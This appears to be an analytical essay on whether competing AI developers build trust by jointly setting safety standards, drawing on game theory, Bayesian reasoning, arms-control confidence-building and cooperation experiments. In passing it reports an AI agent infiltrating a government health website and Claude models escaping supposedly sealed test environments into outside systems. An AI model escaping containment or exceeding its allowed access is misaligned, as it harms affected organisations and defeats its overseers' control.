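# Whether Competing AI Developers Build Trust by Setting Safety Standards Together

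## Why rival AI developers need to trust one another on safety

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and compete for customers, staff and computer chips. Each also spends money and time on safeguards, including testing for dangerous abilities, defending against theft and misuse, and delaying releases to fix problems found in testing. Rivals have begun to develop some of these safeguards together, and many people expect this to build trust between them.

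Trust here means that one developer believes, strongly enough to act on it, that a rival will keep its safety measures even when it could gain by dropping them. Joint standard-setting means working together to agree on common safety tests, thresholds, reporting rules or safeguards, whether or not the developers publish a text at the end. Setting standards together may not build trust, because engineers from two companies can sit on a committee for years and learn little about what either company would do when a big product launch is at stake.

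### What a developer gives up

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes in the cost of safeguards both direct expenses (better data, testing, research into a system's social effects) and the business a company forgoes. A company that caps the speed of its self-driving vehicles for safety has a slower product to sell, and one that refuses to build some kinds of facial recognition loses the revenue. The largest loss may be a company's lead over its rivals, because the first company to sell a new kind of system can patent it or keep its workings secret, make switching inconvenient for customers, and get scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else.

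If one company cuts its safety testing to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own testing. If they all do, they end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. This is the "race to the bottom". Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which are also in a hurry, have avoided one because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe medicines expensive for the firms that sell them. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators have trouble measuring the risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the same competitive pressure six years later, among companies with multi-billion-dollar valuations and fast-growing pay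 packages.

This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, which may be false. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, watch what customers want and wait until the law is clearer, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are analyzing the more pessimistic cases. They also assume that companies are motivated only by profit, though they say they don't believe this. They define cooperation narrowly, as maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, so a company can cooperate and still compete as hard as it likes on everything else.

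### Rivals, governments and the public

Developers have three audiences for their safety work. Users want to know whether a product is safe to use, governments want to oversee systems that could do serious damage, and other developers want to know whether they will be alone in holding back.

A government that doesn't trust a developer can legislate. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would make safety and security protections mandatory for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator and significant penalties. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's infiltration of a government health website. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Anthropic can't fine OpenAI or send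 inspectors into its offices. Its main protection against a rival's carelessness is to abandon restraint that the rival doesn't match, which makes matters worse for everyone. Members of the public have even less power, since they can only decline to buy.

The three kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed that the race should slow, which might be a good sign for relations among them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called the informal agreement a cartel. The main question here is whether rivals come to trust one another, and greater trust from ministers or customers doesn't show that they do.

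### What rivals can standardise

Tests are the natural place to begin. Two developers that both claim to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack may be using different tasks, different amounts of effort to draw out the ability, and different definitions of success, so neither can learn much from the other's result. A common test makes their results comparable. A threshold then sets the result at which extra precautions must start, and a standard for safeguards specifies those precautions. Incident reporting rules define what counts as an incident, how quickly a developer must report it, and to whom. Audit rules cover who may inspect a developer and with what access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI to accredit the auditors, according to a Chinese-language news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

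Felstead lists other ways rivals could cooperate, including pooling computing power for safety work, building models for use in evaluations, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Pooling computing power is joint research and needs no common rule. An agreement to pause is a standard, and probably the one that would be the most demanding for participants. It is also the hardest to reconcile with American competition law, since a court could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and courts ordinarily condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. Developers can therefore have honest legal reasons for agreeing only on tests, and outsiders should be slow to attribute every gap in their agreements to distrust.

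### How much trust is enough

In what game theorists call an "assurance game", or "stag hunt", each side prefers to cooperate, but only if it is sure enough that the other will. In the example below, two developers each choose whether to keep or drop their safeguards. The payoffs are invented. The first number in each cell is the row developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops them |
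|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps its safeguards** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer drops them** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers keep their safeguards, each gets a payoff of 4 and would get only 3 by dropping them alone, so neither has a reason to stop. If both have dropped them, each gets 2 and would get 0 by restoring them alone, so neither has a reason to start again. Either state can last, and which one the developers end up in depends on what they expect of each other.

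Let *p* be the probability that the developer puts on its rival keeping its safeguards. Then:

- keeping them is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average;
- dropping them is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Keeping safeguards is at least as good for a developer as dropping them when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when the probability *p* that its rival keeps its own is at least 2/3. A developer that puts this probability at 60% will still drop its safeguards, for an expected payoff of 2.6 rather than 2.4, because it fears being the only one to keep them. It will do so even though it would much prefer that both keep them and thinks its rival probably will.

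A developer deciding whether to keep its safeguards has to consider what its rival intends and, because the rival faces the same decision, what the rival believes about it. Two companies that both want to keep their safeguards may both drop them because each doubts that the other trusts it to keep them. This is a reason to think that an event that both companies see, and that each knows the other has seen, could do more to build trust than private assurances.

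No amount of trust is enough if a developer that drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a few months' lead has become very valuable. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its safeguards, dropping safeguards is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, and keeping them is worth 4*p*. Keeping them is at least as good only if *p* is 2 or more, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a developer certain that its rival will keep its safeguards does better by dropping its own, getting 5 instead of 4.

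The dilemma can be less severe if developers face the same choice repeatedly, because a breach now loses them cooperation later. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. With the numbers above, suppose that a rival who catches a breach drops its own safeguards for good. The developer that commits the breach gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it does at least as well by keeping its safeguards whenever *d* is at least 1/3, which is not a demanding condition. But the calculation assumes that the rival spots the breach at once and that there are later rounds. Askell and colleagues doubt both assumptions. It may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, with no clear violation for others to respond to, and very fast progress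 in AI would make the contest more like a single round.

Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so nobody knows whether the true figure is nearer to 3 or to 5. In Askell and colleagues' analysis, a close race raises it. The figure could also differ between safeguards, because an inexpensive test that delays a launch by two days has different payoffs from a six-month pause.

Besides trust, Askell and colleagues name four features of the payoffs that make cooperation easier. Each of them lowers the 2/3 in the example.

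| Factor | Change to the original payoffs | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: more to gain if both keep safeguards | 4 becomes 6 | 2/5 |
| Low exposure: less to lose by keeping them alone | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage: less to gain by dropping them alone | 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside: a worse result if both drop them | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

A standard can work without making competitors trust one another more. OpenAI's blog post *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives two examples. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a maker that complied had little to fear from one that didn't. A company that departs from the USB standard ends up with a connector that won't fit most devices. Companies have reason to follow both standards whether or not they trust their competitors. Similarly, if AI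 developers keep their safeguards after agreeing on a standard, the reason may be trust, or it may be that they no longer benefit from dropping them.

### What a signature is worth

A developer has to judge from evidence how trustworthy its rival is, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change that judgment. The strength of an action as evidence depends on how much more often a trustworthy rival would take it than an untrustworthy one would.

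A developer learns little from a rival's signature on an industry pledge if "safe" developers, meaning those that would keep their safeguards under pressure, are only slightly more likely to sign than unsafe ones. For example, a developer might think there is a 50% chance that its rival is safe. Perhaps 95% of safe developers would sign the pledge, and 90% of unsafe ones would too, because signing is easy and refusing looks bad. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe developers, 185 would then sign, and 95 of those would be safe. After seeing its rival sign, the developer should therefore raise its estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

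Refusing to sign is more informative than signing. Only 5 safe developers refuse, compared with 10 unsafe ones, so a refusal should lower the belief that a developer is safe from 50% to 33%. Such a pledge can expose the occasional company that won't sign while barely improving the reputation of those that do.

To raise its confidence in a rival from 50% to the 2/3 that the assurance game requires, a developer would have to see the rival do something that safe developers do twice as often as unsafe ones, say 80% of the time against 40%. Thirteen pledges of the first kind would also be enough if they were independent, but pledges signed by the same companies under the same political pressure are not. Better evidence comes from acts that are easy for a company that means to keep its safeguards and damaging for one that doesn't. For example, an honest developer that opens its test records to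 an outsider gives up some secrecy, while a dishonest one would be exposed. Governments had the same difficulty with each other's troop movements when the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe opened in 1973.

### How trust would show

The best sign that a developer trusts a rival is conduct that would hurt the developer if the rival turned out to be unreliable. Executives' public remarks about their competitors are a weaker sign because, like signing an agreement, they carry little risk.

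Giving a rival a model before its release requires trust, because the rival learns what the model can do and roughly when it will reach the market, and might use either fact. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models, but only on models already public, which Felstead counts as a possible shortfall. In 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement for further tests. It would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, excluded unreleased models, and barred both from retaining the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarizes The Information's article *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A company can already learn a fair amount about a rival's commercial model by paying for an account, so neither arrangement put much at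 risk. Both show a willingness to work together, but they are weak evidence of trust.

Reporting one's own failures is another sign of trust, since competitors can use the report in a sales pitch while keeping quiet about their own failures. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The admission was damaging, but it is weaker evidence of trust in rivals than it looks, because the affected organisations might have found out anyway and because a company can confess to satisfy governments or customers. A developer would give much stronger evidence of trust by telling its competitors about a near-miss that no outsider could have discovered.

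Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Distrust of rivals has shaped the talks over how to do this. According to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in October 2026, the companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A company may take these ordinary commercial precautions and still believe that its rival is careful about safety. But information about a model's risks can overlap with information about how it works, so a developer that doesn't trust its rivals with trade secrets may withhold what they need in order to trust its safeguards.

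The strongest sign of trust would be a developer waiting when it could move first. OpenAI promised something like this in its charter, saying that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise requires nothing of OpenAI until that happens. A more recent case, from autumn 2026, is ambiguous. IBTimes Australia points out that weeks after the four chief executives agreed that the race should slow, Anthropic released a new small model and OpenAI began rolling out a new interface on the same day, 7 October, and Google announced a workplace agent the next day. These launches don't strictly contradict what the executives had endorsed, which concerned how fast the most advanced abilities improve, and a cheaper model needn't advance those. But they don't show the developers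 waiting, either. A delay would count as a sign of trust only if a rival could exploit it and the developer accepted it without being forced to by a court or regulator.

### The argument of 2019

OpenAI argued early on that joint safety work can itself build trust. Its 2019 post, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, listed three ways for a company to convince others that it will develop AI safely: being open about what it spends on safety, publicly committing to a high standard, and taking part in "joint work to find acceptable safety benchmarks".

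A company is more likely to cooperate on safety if it expects its rivals to do the same, so it can help when a rival credibly reveals its intentions and actions. Askell and colleagues think joint research is one way to reveal them. When companies work on a problem together, public information about the joint investment and conversations between their staff give each company a steadier idea of what the others are doing than secrecy would allow. Their suggestions include coordinating on particular benchmarks and building shared datasets for safety research. Trust can then grow, because if one company demonstrably trusts another more, the other should trust it more in return. Distrust can grow in the same way, so they see value in a little forgiveness, which keeps one misread action from ending the arrangement. They also suggest that companies open up gradually, which leaves less to gain by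 cheating at any single step.

The argument that shared benchmark work builds trust between rival AI developers is sensible but entirely theoretical. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote it, had no example of this happening, and they called their analysis the beginning of a research programme. A company that intends to cut corners has good reasons to join a benchmark project, because it learns how its rivals test and gets a say in how hard the benchmark is. As with a pledge, taking part is evidence of good intentions only if such a company would be more likely to stay away, or would reveal its intentions after joining. Joint research may also produce better and cheaper safeguards, a benefit that Askell and colleagues count separately from trust. Cheaper safeguards make cooperation easier whatever the companies think of each other.

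They also say that joint work builds trust through two channels, public information and private conversation, and had no need in 2019 to say which mattered more. In practice, either can easily happen without the other. Two developers can spend a year working on a benchmark together and never publish it, and a third can adopt a published benchmark it did not help write.

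## The view that negotiating safety measures creates the trust

If two developers design a benchmark together and a third adopts it later, all three run the same test. On the process view, the first two also gain a reason to trust each other that the third lacks, because the trust comes from the joint work and the benchmark is largely a by-product.

### Macintosh's transformation view

Arms control researchers developed this idea for governments. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) for a step that should make a rival less fearful and less uncertain, such as giving notice of a military exercise or inviting observers to it. In *Confidence building in the arms control process*, Macintosh (1996) sorted these measures by what they do. Some provide information (data on forces, exchanges of officers, hot lines), some let states verify it (observers, inspections, overflights),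 and some constrain armies, for instance by banning threatening manoeuvres near a border.

Macintosh also proposed a "transformation view", in which the process of confidence building amounts to more than the sum of its measures. Policymakers begin with at least the aim of improving some part of a hostile relationship. As they explore, negotiate and carry out possible measures, they develop written and unwritten habits of working together. If this goes far enough, the states end up with settled rules for how they cooperate and compete, and their idea of normal behaviour changes. They are then more likely to handle a dispute without fighting. It follows that states should get little from copying another region's list of measures without working out together why they need them.

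Macintosh said that the process can bring about a large change when conditions are supportive, and that it focuses and amplifies a potential for better relations. This is a more modest claim than saying the process can create that potential between states that prefer to be enemies. Applied to AI, his view suggests that joint work can help developers in an assurance game, where doubt is the obstacle, but offers much less to developers in a prisoner's dilemma.

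Mautner-Markhof expressed a similar idea in her preface to *Processes of International Negotiations*, a 1989 collection by researchers and negotiators from both Cold War blocs. She wrote that negotiations themselves become confidence-building measures when they make relations between states more predictable, fair and secure.

The transformation view is hard to test because it depends on "supportive conditions". If two rivals get on better after a round of talks, a supporter can credit the process. If they don't, the supporter can say that conditions were wrong or that the parties weren't negotiating sincerely. Specifying the mechanisms by which talks could create trust, and what an observer would see if each were working, would make the view easier to test.

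### How the work could create trust

Negotiators can learn what a rival fears and why. A paper on the website of the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the European talks of the 1970s, includes discussions of threat perceptions among the dialogues that build confidence. An AI developer might fear a lawsuit. Suppose one developer asks another for the full transcripts of a dangerous-capability test, and the other refuses. If the first thinks that 30% of safe developers and 60% of unsafe ones would refuse, its belief that the rival is safe should fall from 50% to 33%. It might then learn in a working group that the rival's lawyers forbid all such transfers because they worry about competition law. Safe and unsafe developers with such lawyers would refuse equally often, so the refusal isn't evidence either way, and the belief should return to 50%. Talks of this kind restore trust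 lost through a misunderstanding, but they don't raise it above where it started.

If developers learn about each other's fears, they should get better at predicting each other. A researcher could ask staff at each company, before and after a year of talks, to predict how the rival would respond to a failed test a week before launch or to the theft of a model, and then compare the predictions with what the rival later did. The drafts should also change, so that the developer that wanted transcripts might settle for a summary that an outsider has checked against them. But a developer may also learn that its rival isn't worried about the danger at all, and it will then trust the rival less even though it can predict the rival better.

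Working together can also give rivals shared concepts and test methods, without which they easily misread each other's results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a step of a cyberattack on each independent attempt. A developer that gives it one attempt will probably see it fail, while a developer that gives it ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Both can truthfully report that they tested for the ability. Engineers who designed the test together know to ask how many attempts the model got, what tools it had and who decided what counted as a success.

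One could check this by giving the same raw test record to engineers at both companies and at the third company, which only read the text of the standard. The process view would be supported if the engineers who worked on the standard agreed with each other more often than with those at the third company. Agreement between the first two companies wouldn't be enough, since a well-written standard could also produce it. Comparing participants with adopters would be useful for testing all of these mechanisms, because it is the most direct way to separate the effect of the process from the effect of the standard.

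Personal ties are perhaps what people think of first. Macintosh's list of measures includes exchanges of personnel, joint training and seminars. An engineer who sees an alarming test result can call a counterpart she knows at the other company and ask whether his team has seen it too, days before the two legal departments would agree on the wording of a letter. Signs of a useful tie would be warnings that arrive before the official ones, and contact that continues after the working group has closed or during public disputes between the chief executives. Friendly dinners wouldn't be enough evidence of one. These ties can also be lost when people change jobs.

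Of the mechanisms, Bayes' rule best describes the fourth. In a working group, a developer can reveal an embarrassing failure that an unsafe rival would hide, such as a safeguard that stopped working for a week without anyone noticing. Suppose that 60% of safe developers and 15% of unsafe ones would disclose such a failure, and that a listener is initially 50% confident that the speaker is safe. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe developers, 75 would disclose the failure, and 60 of those would be safe. The disclosure should therefore raise the listener's confidence to 80%, above the 2/3 that the assurance game in the previous section required.

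The other 125 developers keep quiet. Only 40 of them are safe, so once the listener knows they had a failure they could report, their silence should lower its belief that each is safe to 32%. Averaged over all 200 developers, belief stays at 50%, as it always does when the listener's percentages are right. By this route, joint work separates developers who deserve more trust from those who deserve less, without raising the average level of trust. This can still produce a lot of cooperation, because the listener can now rely on 75 developers, whereas at 50% it would have relied on none.

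A private group has an advantage over a public announcement because more developers would confess to it. Perhaps only 10% of safe developers and 1% of unsafe ones would confess the same failure to the press. A public confession would be stronger evidence, raising belief that the developer is safe to 91%, but just 11 developers in 200 would make one. However, once unsafe developers notice that private confessions earn trust, they may start bringing small, harmless failures to the meetings. When 30% of them do so, a disclosure raises belief only to 2/3, and if more do, it no longer raises belief enough to earn trust. If the mechanism is real, we should see developers disclosing failures that no outsider could have found, and those who disclose should later keep their safeguards more often than those who stay silent.

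Finally, small agreements can prepare developers for larger ones. Two developers might first agree on a common format for test results, then exchange the results, then let each other's staff rerun some of the tests. Suppose that safe developers keep a small agreement 98% of the time and unsafe ones 80% of the time. If one developer initially gives the other a 50% chance of being safe, one kept agreement raises that to about 55%, and four raise it to 69%. As with the pledges discussed earlier, this assumes that each agreement is an independent test. A developer that plans to break the large agreement has good reason to keep the first four, so four kept agreements would be hardly more evidence of safety than one.

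On this view, the agreements have to become more demanding, with each requiring something the previous one didn't. An observer should also see negotiators cite how the last agreement went when they argue for the next, and a breach of a small agreement hold up a large one. Ten years of agreements only on minor matters such as file formats would be evidence against this view.

### What happens when people talk before a dilemma

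Experimenters have studied a small-scale version of this since the late 1950s. They put people in a social dilemma, meaning a prisoner's dilemma or its equivalent for a larger group, and let some of them talk first. Nothing they say is binding, so a theory in which people care only about their own earnings predicts that talking will make no difference.

Talking makes a large difference to cooperation in experiments. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analyzed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results, especially the role of language in encouraging cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements of communication's effect on cooperation and got an average of *d* = 1.01, where *d* is the difference between two groups'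 averages divided by the spread of individual results. If cooperation followed a bell curve, an average person who had talked would be more cooperative than about 84% of those who hadn't. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21, compared with 0.46 for written messages. Talking also helped more in larger groups.

These averages show that talking works but not why, and the process view requires that people cooperate because of what they have come to believe about each other. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment at the University of Amsterdam designed to separate the possible reasons. Pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other got nothing. One group chose before meeting their partners. A second group met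 in silence for ten seconds before choosing. A third talked for two minutes but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, which ruled out promises. A fourth talked for two minutes about anything. Participants also estimated, before and after the meeting, how likely their partner was to cooperate. The results below cover the 276 people who remained after He and colleagues excluded friends and rule-breakers.

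| Contact before choosing | Share who cooperated | Average belief, afterwards, that the partner would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 34% |
| Ten seconds of silence | 24% | 37% |
| Two minutes of talk, no promises | 43% | 55% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 70% |

Seeing the other person's face had almost no effect on cooperation. Talk without promises doubled it, and free talk nearly doubled it again. Using the choices of people in the other groups who held the same beliefs, he and colleagues estimated that the free talkers would have cooperated 62% of the time if talking had changed only their beliefs. They attribute the rise from 21% to 62%, about 74% of the total effect, to people judging what sort of partner they had, and the remaining 15 percentage points to people feeling bound by their promises.

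The judgments were also partly right. After free talk, participants rated partners who went on to cooperate 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than partners who went on to defect. The gap was 16 points after talk without promises, which is only weakly statistically significant, and about 2 points after silence. This is good evidence for the process view because people formed a belief about a partner from talking, acted on it and were often correct, which is the sense of trust that matters here. However, He and colleagues note that two studies of television game shows found no link between partners' choices, even though the contestants could talk freely.

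Promises in this experiment were also much better evidence of cooperation than the industry pledge in the earlier example, which nearly everyone would sign. Of the 57 free talkers who cooperated, 54 (95%) had made some kind of promise, compared with 7 of the 17 (41%) who defected. At those rates, hearing a promise would raise a 50% belief that the speaker will cooperate to 70%, possibly because some people dislike lying to someone's face, even for money. Signing a pledge for a company probably causes little of that discomfort.

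*Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reviews several earlier experiments in which participants could announce how much they meant to contribute to a common fund but could not discuss it. The announcements didn't raise contributions, and in one experiment contributions fell. These results also fit the process view well, since they suggest that stating an intention does little unless people can also talk it through.

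Hoenow and Pourviseh's own experiment supports the view less. They had 216 villagers in northern Namibia decide how much to give to a common fund. Some groups didn't talk first, some talked about an unrelated topic before they knew about the game, and some discussed the game itself. Unrelated talk raised contributions, and discussing the game raised them further, mostly among people who weren't already close. But the villagers' expectations of what others would give hardly changed. They seem to have given more because they felt they ought to keep to what the group had agreed, not because they trusted one another more. The two experiments differ in many ways, but their results may differ because the Dutch participants were strangers with a lot to learn about each other, while the villagers already knew their neighbours. Rival AI developers are somewhere in between, since their staff often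 know one another but their boards' intentions are much harder to see.

In laboratory experiments, communication also compares well with enforcement as a way to raise cooperation. In *Institutions and cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) reviewed six decades of experiments on nine features of social dilemmas and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation the most. An earlier meta-analysis, *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, put the effect of rewards at *d* = 0.51 and of punishments at 0.70, both below Balliet's figure for communication. This ranking is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies.

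The participants in these experiments were in a very different position from two AI companies. The Amsterdam participants earned €14.60 on average, made one decision and knew exactly what each outcome would pay. They had no secrets to protect, no lawyers, and nobody to answer to. More importantly, they mostly behaved as if they wanted to cooperate with a cooperator, even though defecting always paid more. In effect, their preferences turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Applying the results to companies requires assuming that a company under pressure from investors has similar preferences, which is roughly the point in dispute.

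### Negotiators and their companies

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the people negotiating don't control what their companies do. Two engineers may come to trust each other completely, but one company's chief executive may still decide to launch early.

Experiments on groups give the objection some support. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of how individuals treat each other and how groups treat each other when their interests partly conflict. Groups were generally more competitive, which Wildschut and colleagues attribute to greater greed and fear of the other side. The gap was wider when a group had to make one decision together and when the conflict of interest was severe. Both conditions are normal for a company deciding whether to delay a product.

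The gap was also wider when the two sides could communicate freely, which means that groups gain less from talking than individuals do. Groups may be slower to believe the other side's assurances, and quicker to take advantage of an opponent they do believe. So the large effects in Balliet's meta-analysis probably overstate what talks between companies would achieve, though nobody knows by how much, because small groups in a laboratory also differ from companies.

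Sending individuals to negotiate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* compared one person facing one person, one person facing a group, a group facing one person, and a group facing a group. Two groups were the most competitive pairing. The two mixed pairings didn't differ significantly from each other, which suggests that dealing with a group makes people competitive about as much as being in one does. A negotiator who sees her counterpart as representing a rival company may therefore be suspicious even when the two meet alone.

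A developer can trust its rival's negotiators much more than it trusts the rival to keep its safeguards. Suppose that after a year of talks it is 90% sure that the negotiators sincerely want to keep them. It thinks the safeguards will survive only if the negotiators are sincere and their executives listen to them when a launch is at stake, and it puts the chance that the executives will listen to sincere negotiators at 60%. Its belief that the rival will keep its safeguards is then 90% of 60%, or 54%, which is too low for the assurance game. Another year of getting to know the negotiators could raise that to at most 60%. If the chance that the executives listen rose to 80%, however, the belief would rise to 72% with no increase in trust in the negotiators.

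Supporters of the process view can reply that the people with power should take part. The OSCE paper describes the involvement of decision-makers and political or military leaders as necessary in dialogue between hostile societies. For AI developers, this means including someone in the talks who can delay a launch, or at least someone who reports directly to the person who can. Executives don't have to attend every meeting on test design, but they do have to make some of the decisions the talks call for, such as approving the disclosure of a failure, because those decisions give the rival evidence about the company.

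Carrying out a measure also involves more of the company than negotiating it. If a developer agrees to let a rival's staff rerun its tests, the developer's security team has to grant access, its lawyers have to approve the terms, and a product manager may have to wait for the result. The rival then sees how the whole organisation behaves when the agreement is inconvenient, which it could not learn from the engineers on the committee. Macintosh included implementation in the process for states, and it seems at least as important for companies.

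These replies answer the objection only for talks that influence decisions inside the company. A working group of junior researchers who can't reach the people who schedule launches can produce good tests and real friendships and still leave the companies as wary of each other as before. One way to tell whether the companies themselves have come to trust each other is to wait until the original negotiators have left. If their successors keep the safeguards and the rival still relies on them, the trust has passed from the people to the companies. By then, though, the successors are probably following the settled rules that Macintosh expected the process to leave behind, and the rival may be relying on those rules more than on the memory of the talks.

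## The view that published, checkable standards create the trust

If rules can outlast the people who negotiated them, trust may come from the rules themselves. On this view, one developer trusts another because both have accepted a precise public standard and somebody checks that they follow it. In the earlier example, the company that adopted the benchmark without helping to write it could then earn as much trust as the two that designed it.

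### What publication does

Suppose two developers privately agree to "test thoroughly" for cyberattack ability before each release, and one of them releases a model after four days of testing. Its rival calls this a breach, the company replies that four days was thorough, and neither can prove the other wrong. A published standard could instead require developers to make ten attempts at each of fifty tasks, using a version of the model without its safeguards, and to publish the results within thirty days. A company that made only six attempts at a task would have broken the standard, even if it considered its testing thorough. Askell and colleagues worried that developers might see no clear violation to respond to, and a precise standard would address that worry.

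A shared text also lets people compare developers, even if they never attended a meeting. This matters more as the number of developers grows. Five developers form ten pairs and ten form forty-five, so building trust pair by pair soon takes more joint projects than the developers have engineers to staff. All of them can read the same standard, as can a company that did not exist when the drafting began. The text also stays the same when staff leave, so a new head of safety who dislikes a requirement can't claim that her predecessor agreed to a weaker one.

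Finally, publishing a standard makes it harder for a developer to abandon. Scholars of international relations use the term "tying hands" for making a promise that is little burden to keep but would do the promiser serious harm to break. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could assure other governments that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They explain that a public commitment helps because audiences at home and abroad can hold the government to it. Dropping a private understanding annoys one rival, but a developer that drops a public standard also has to explain itself to customers, staff and legislators.

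Outsiders who rely on a promise can make it more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who must each convince the other that they will carry out an agreement. If competing firms make expensive changes because they expect cooperation, a well-meaning leader can reveal their intentions just by announcing them. The equivalent for AI might be a bank that rebuilds its systems around models that meet the standard and would switch to another developer if its current one abandoned the standard.

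All of this requires a text that people can read. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, earn royalties from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall. Google can easily pay, but the price may deter some of the researchers and journalists who would otherwise notice a breach.

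### What verification adds

Readers of a published standard can see what would count as a breach, but not whether one has happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The paper argues that openness alone can't do this, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. Public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether a company softened or withheld its worst results.

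An auditor with access to a developer's records can publish a conclusion without publishing the records. This is a large advantage for competitors, since one developer can learn that another ran the required tests without learning how the other's model works. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help careful developers commercially. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safeguards.

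Verification is also possible without publication. Two developers could hire an auditor to check a private agreement, and each would learn a good deal about the other. Nobody else would learn anything, and the developers would face little public embarrassment if they later dropped the agreement. Publication without verification is easier to arrange, but a developer would then know exactly what its rival has promised and have to guess whether the rival is doing it.

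### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The central result of political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A signal therefore builds trust only if it requires a sacrifice that an untrustworthy party would be unwilling to make. A large sacrifice isn't enough if both kinds of party would make it equally readily.

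Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. The computer paired them at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile". Players knew their own type but only the odds of their partner's. They then played two rounds, choosing each time whether to cooperate. These were the payoffs in the second round:

| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
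|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player exploits a cooperating partner | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The partner exploits the player | $0 | $0 |

First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a "stake" between 0.2 and 2. The stake determines whether cooperating in the first round reveals anything. Suppose a partner has a one-in-three chance of being benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up $0.33 times the stake in the first round, whatever the partner does. In return, it gets a one-in-three chance of gaining an extra $0.67 in the second round by exploiting a partner who now trusts it. That chance is worth about $0.22, so pretending is profitable only if the stake is below 2/3.

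A benign player risks less by cooperating than a hostile one does. Compared with defecting, it gains 0.33 times the stake if its partner is benign and loses the same amount if its partner is hostile, for an average loss of 0.11 times the stake. Its expected gain in the second round, from reaching mutual cooperation with a benign partner, is also 0.22, so it should cooperate at any stake below 2. At stakes between 2/3 and 2, only benign players cooperate, so a player's first move reveals its type. In Kydd's theory, some such range exists however little the players trust each other at the start.

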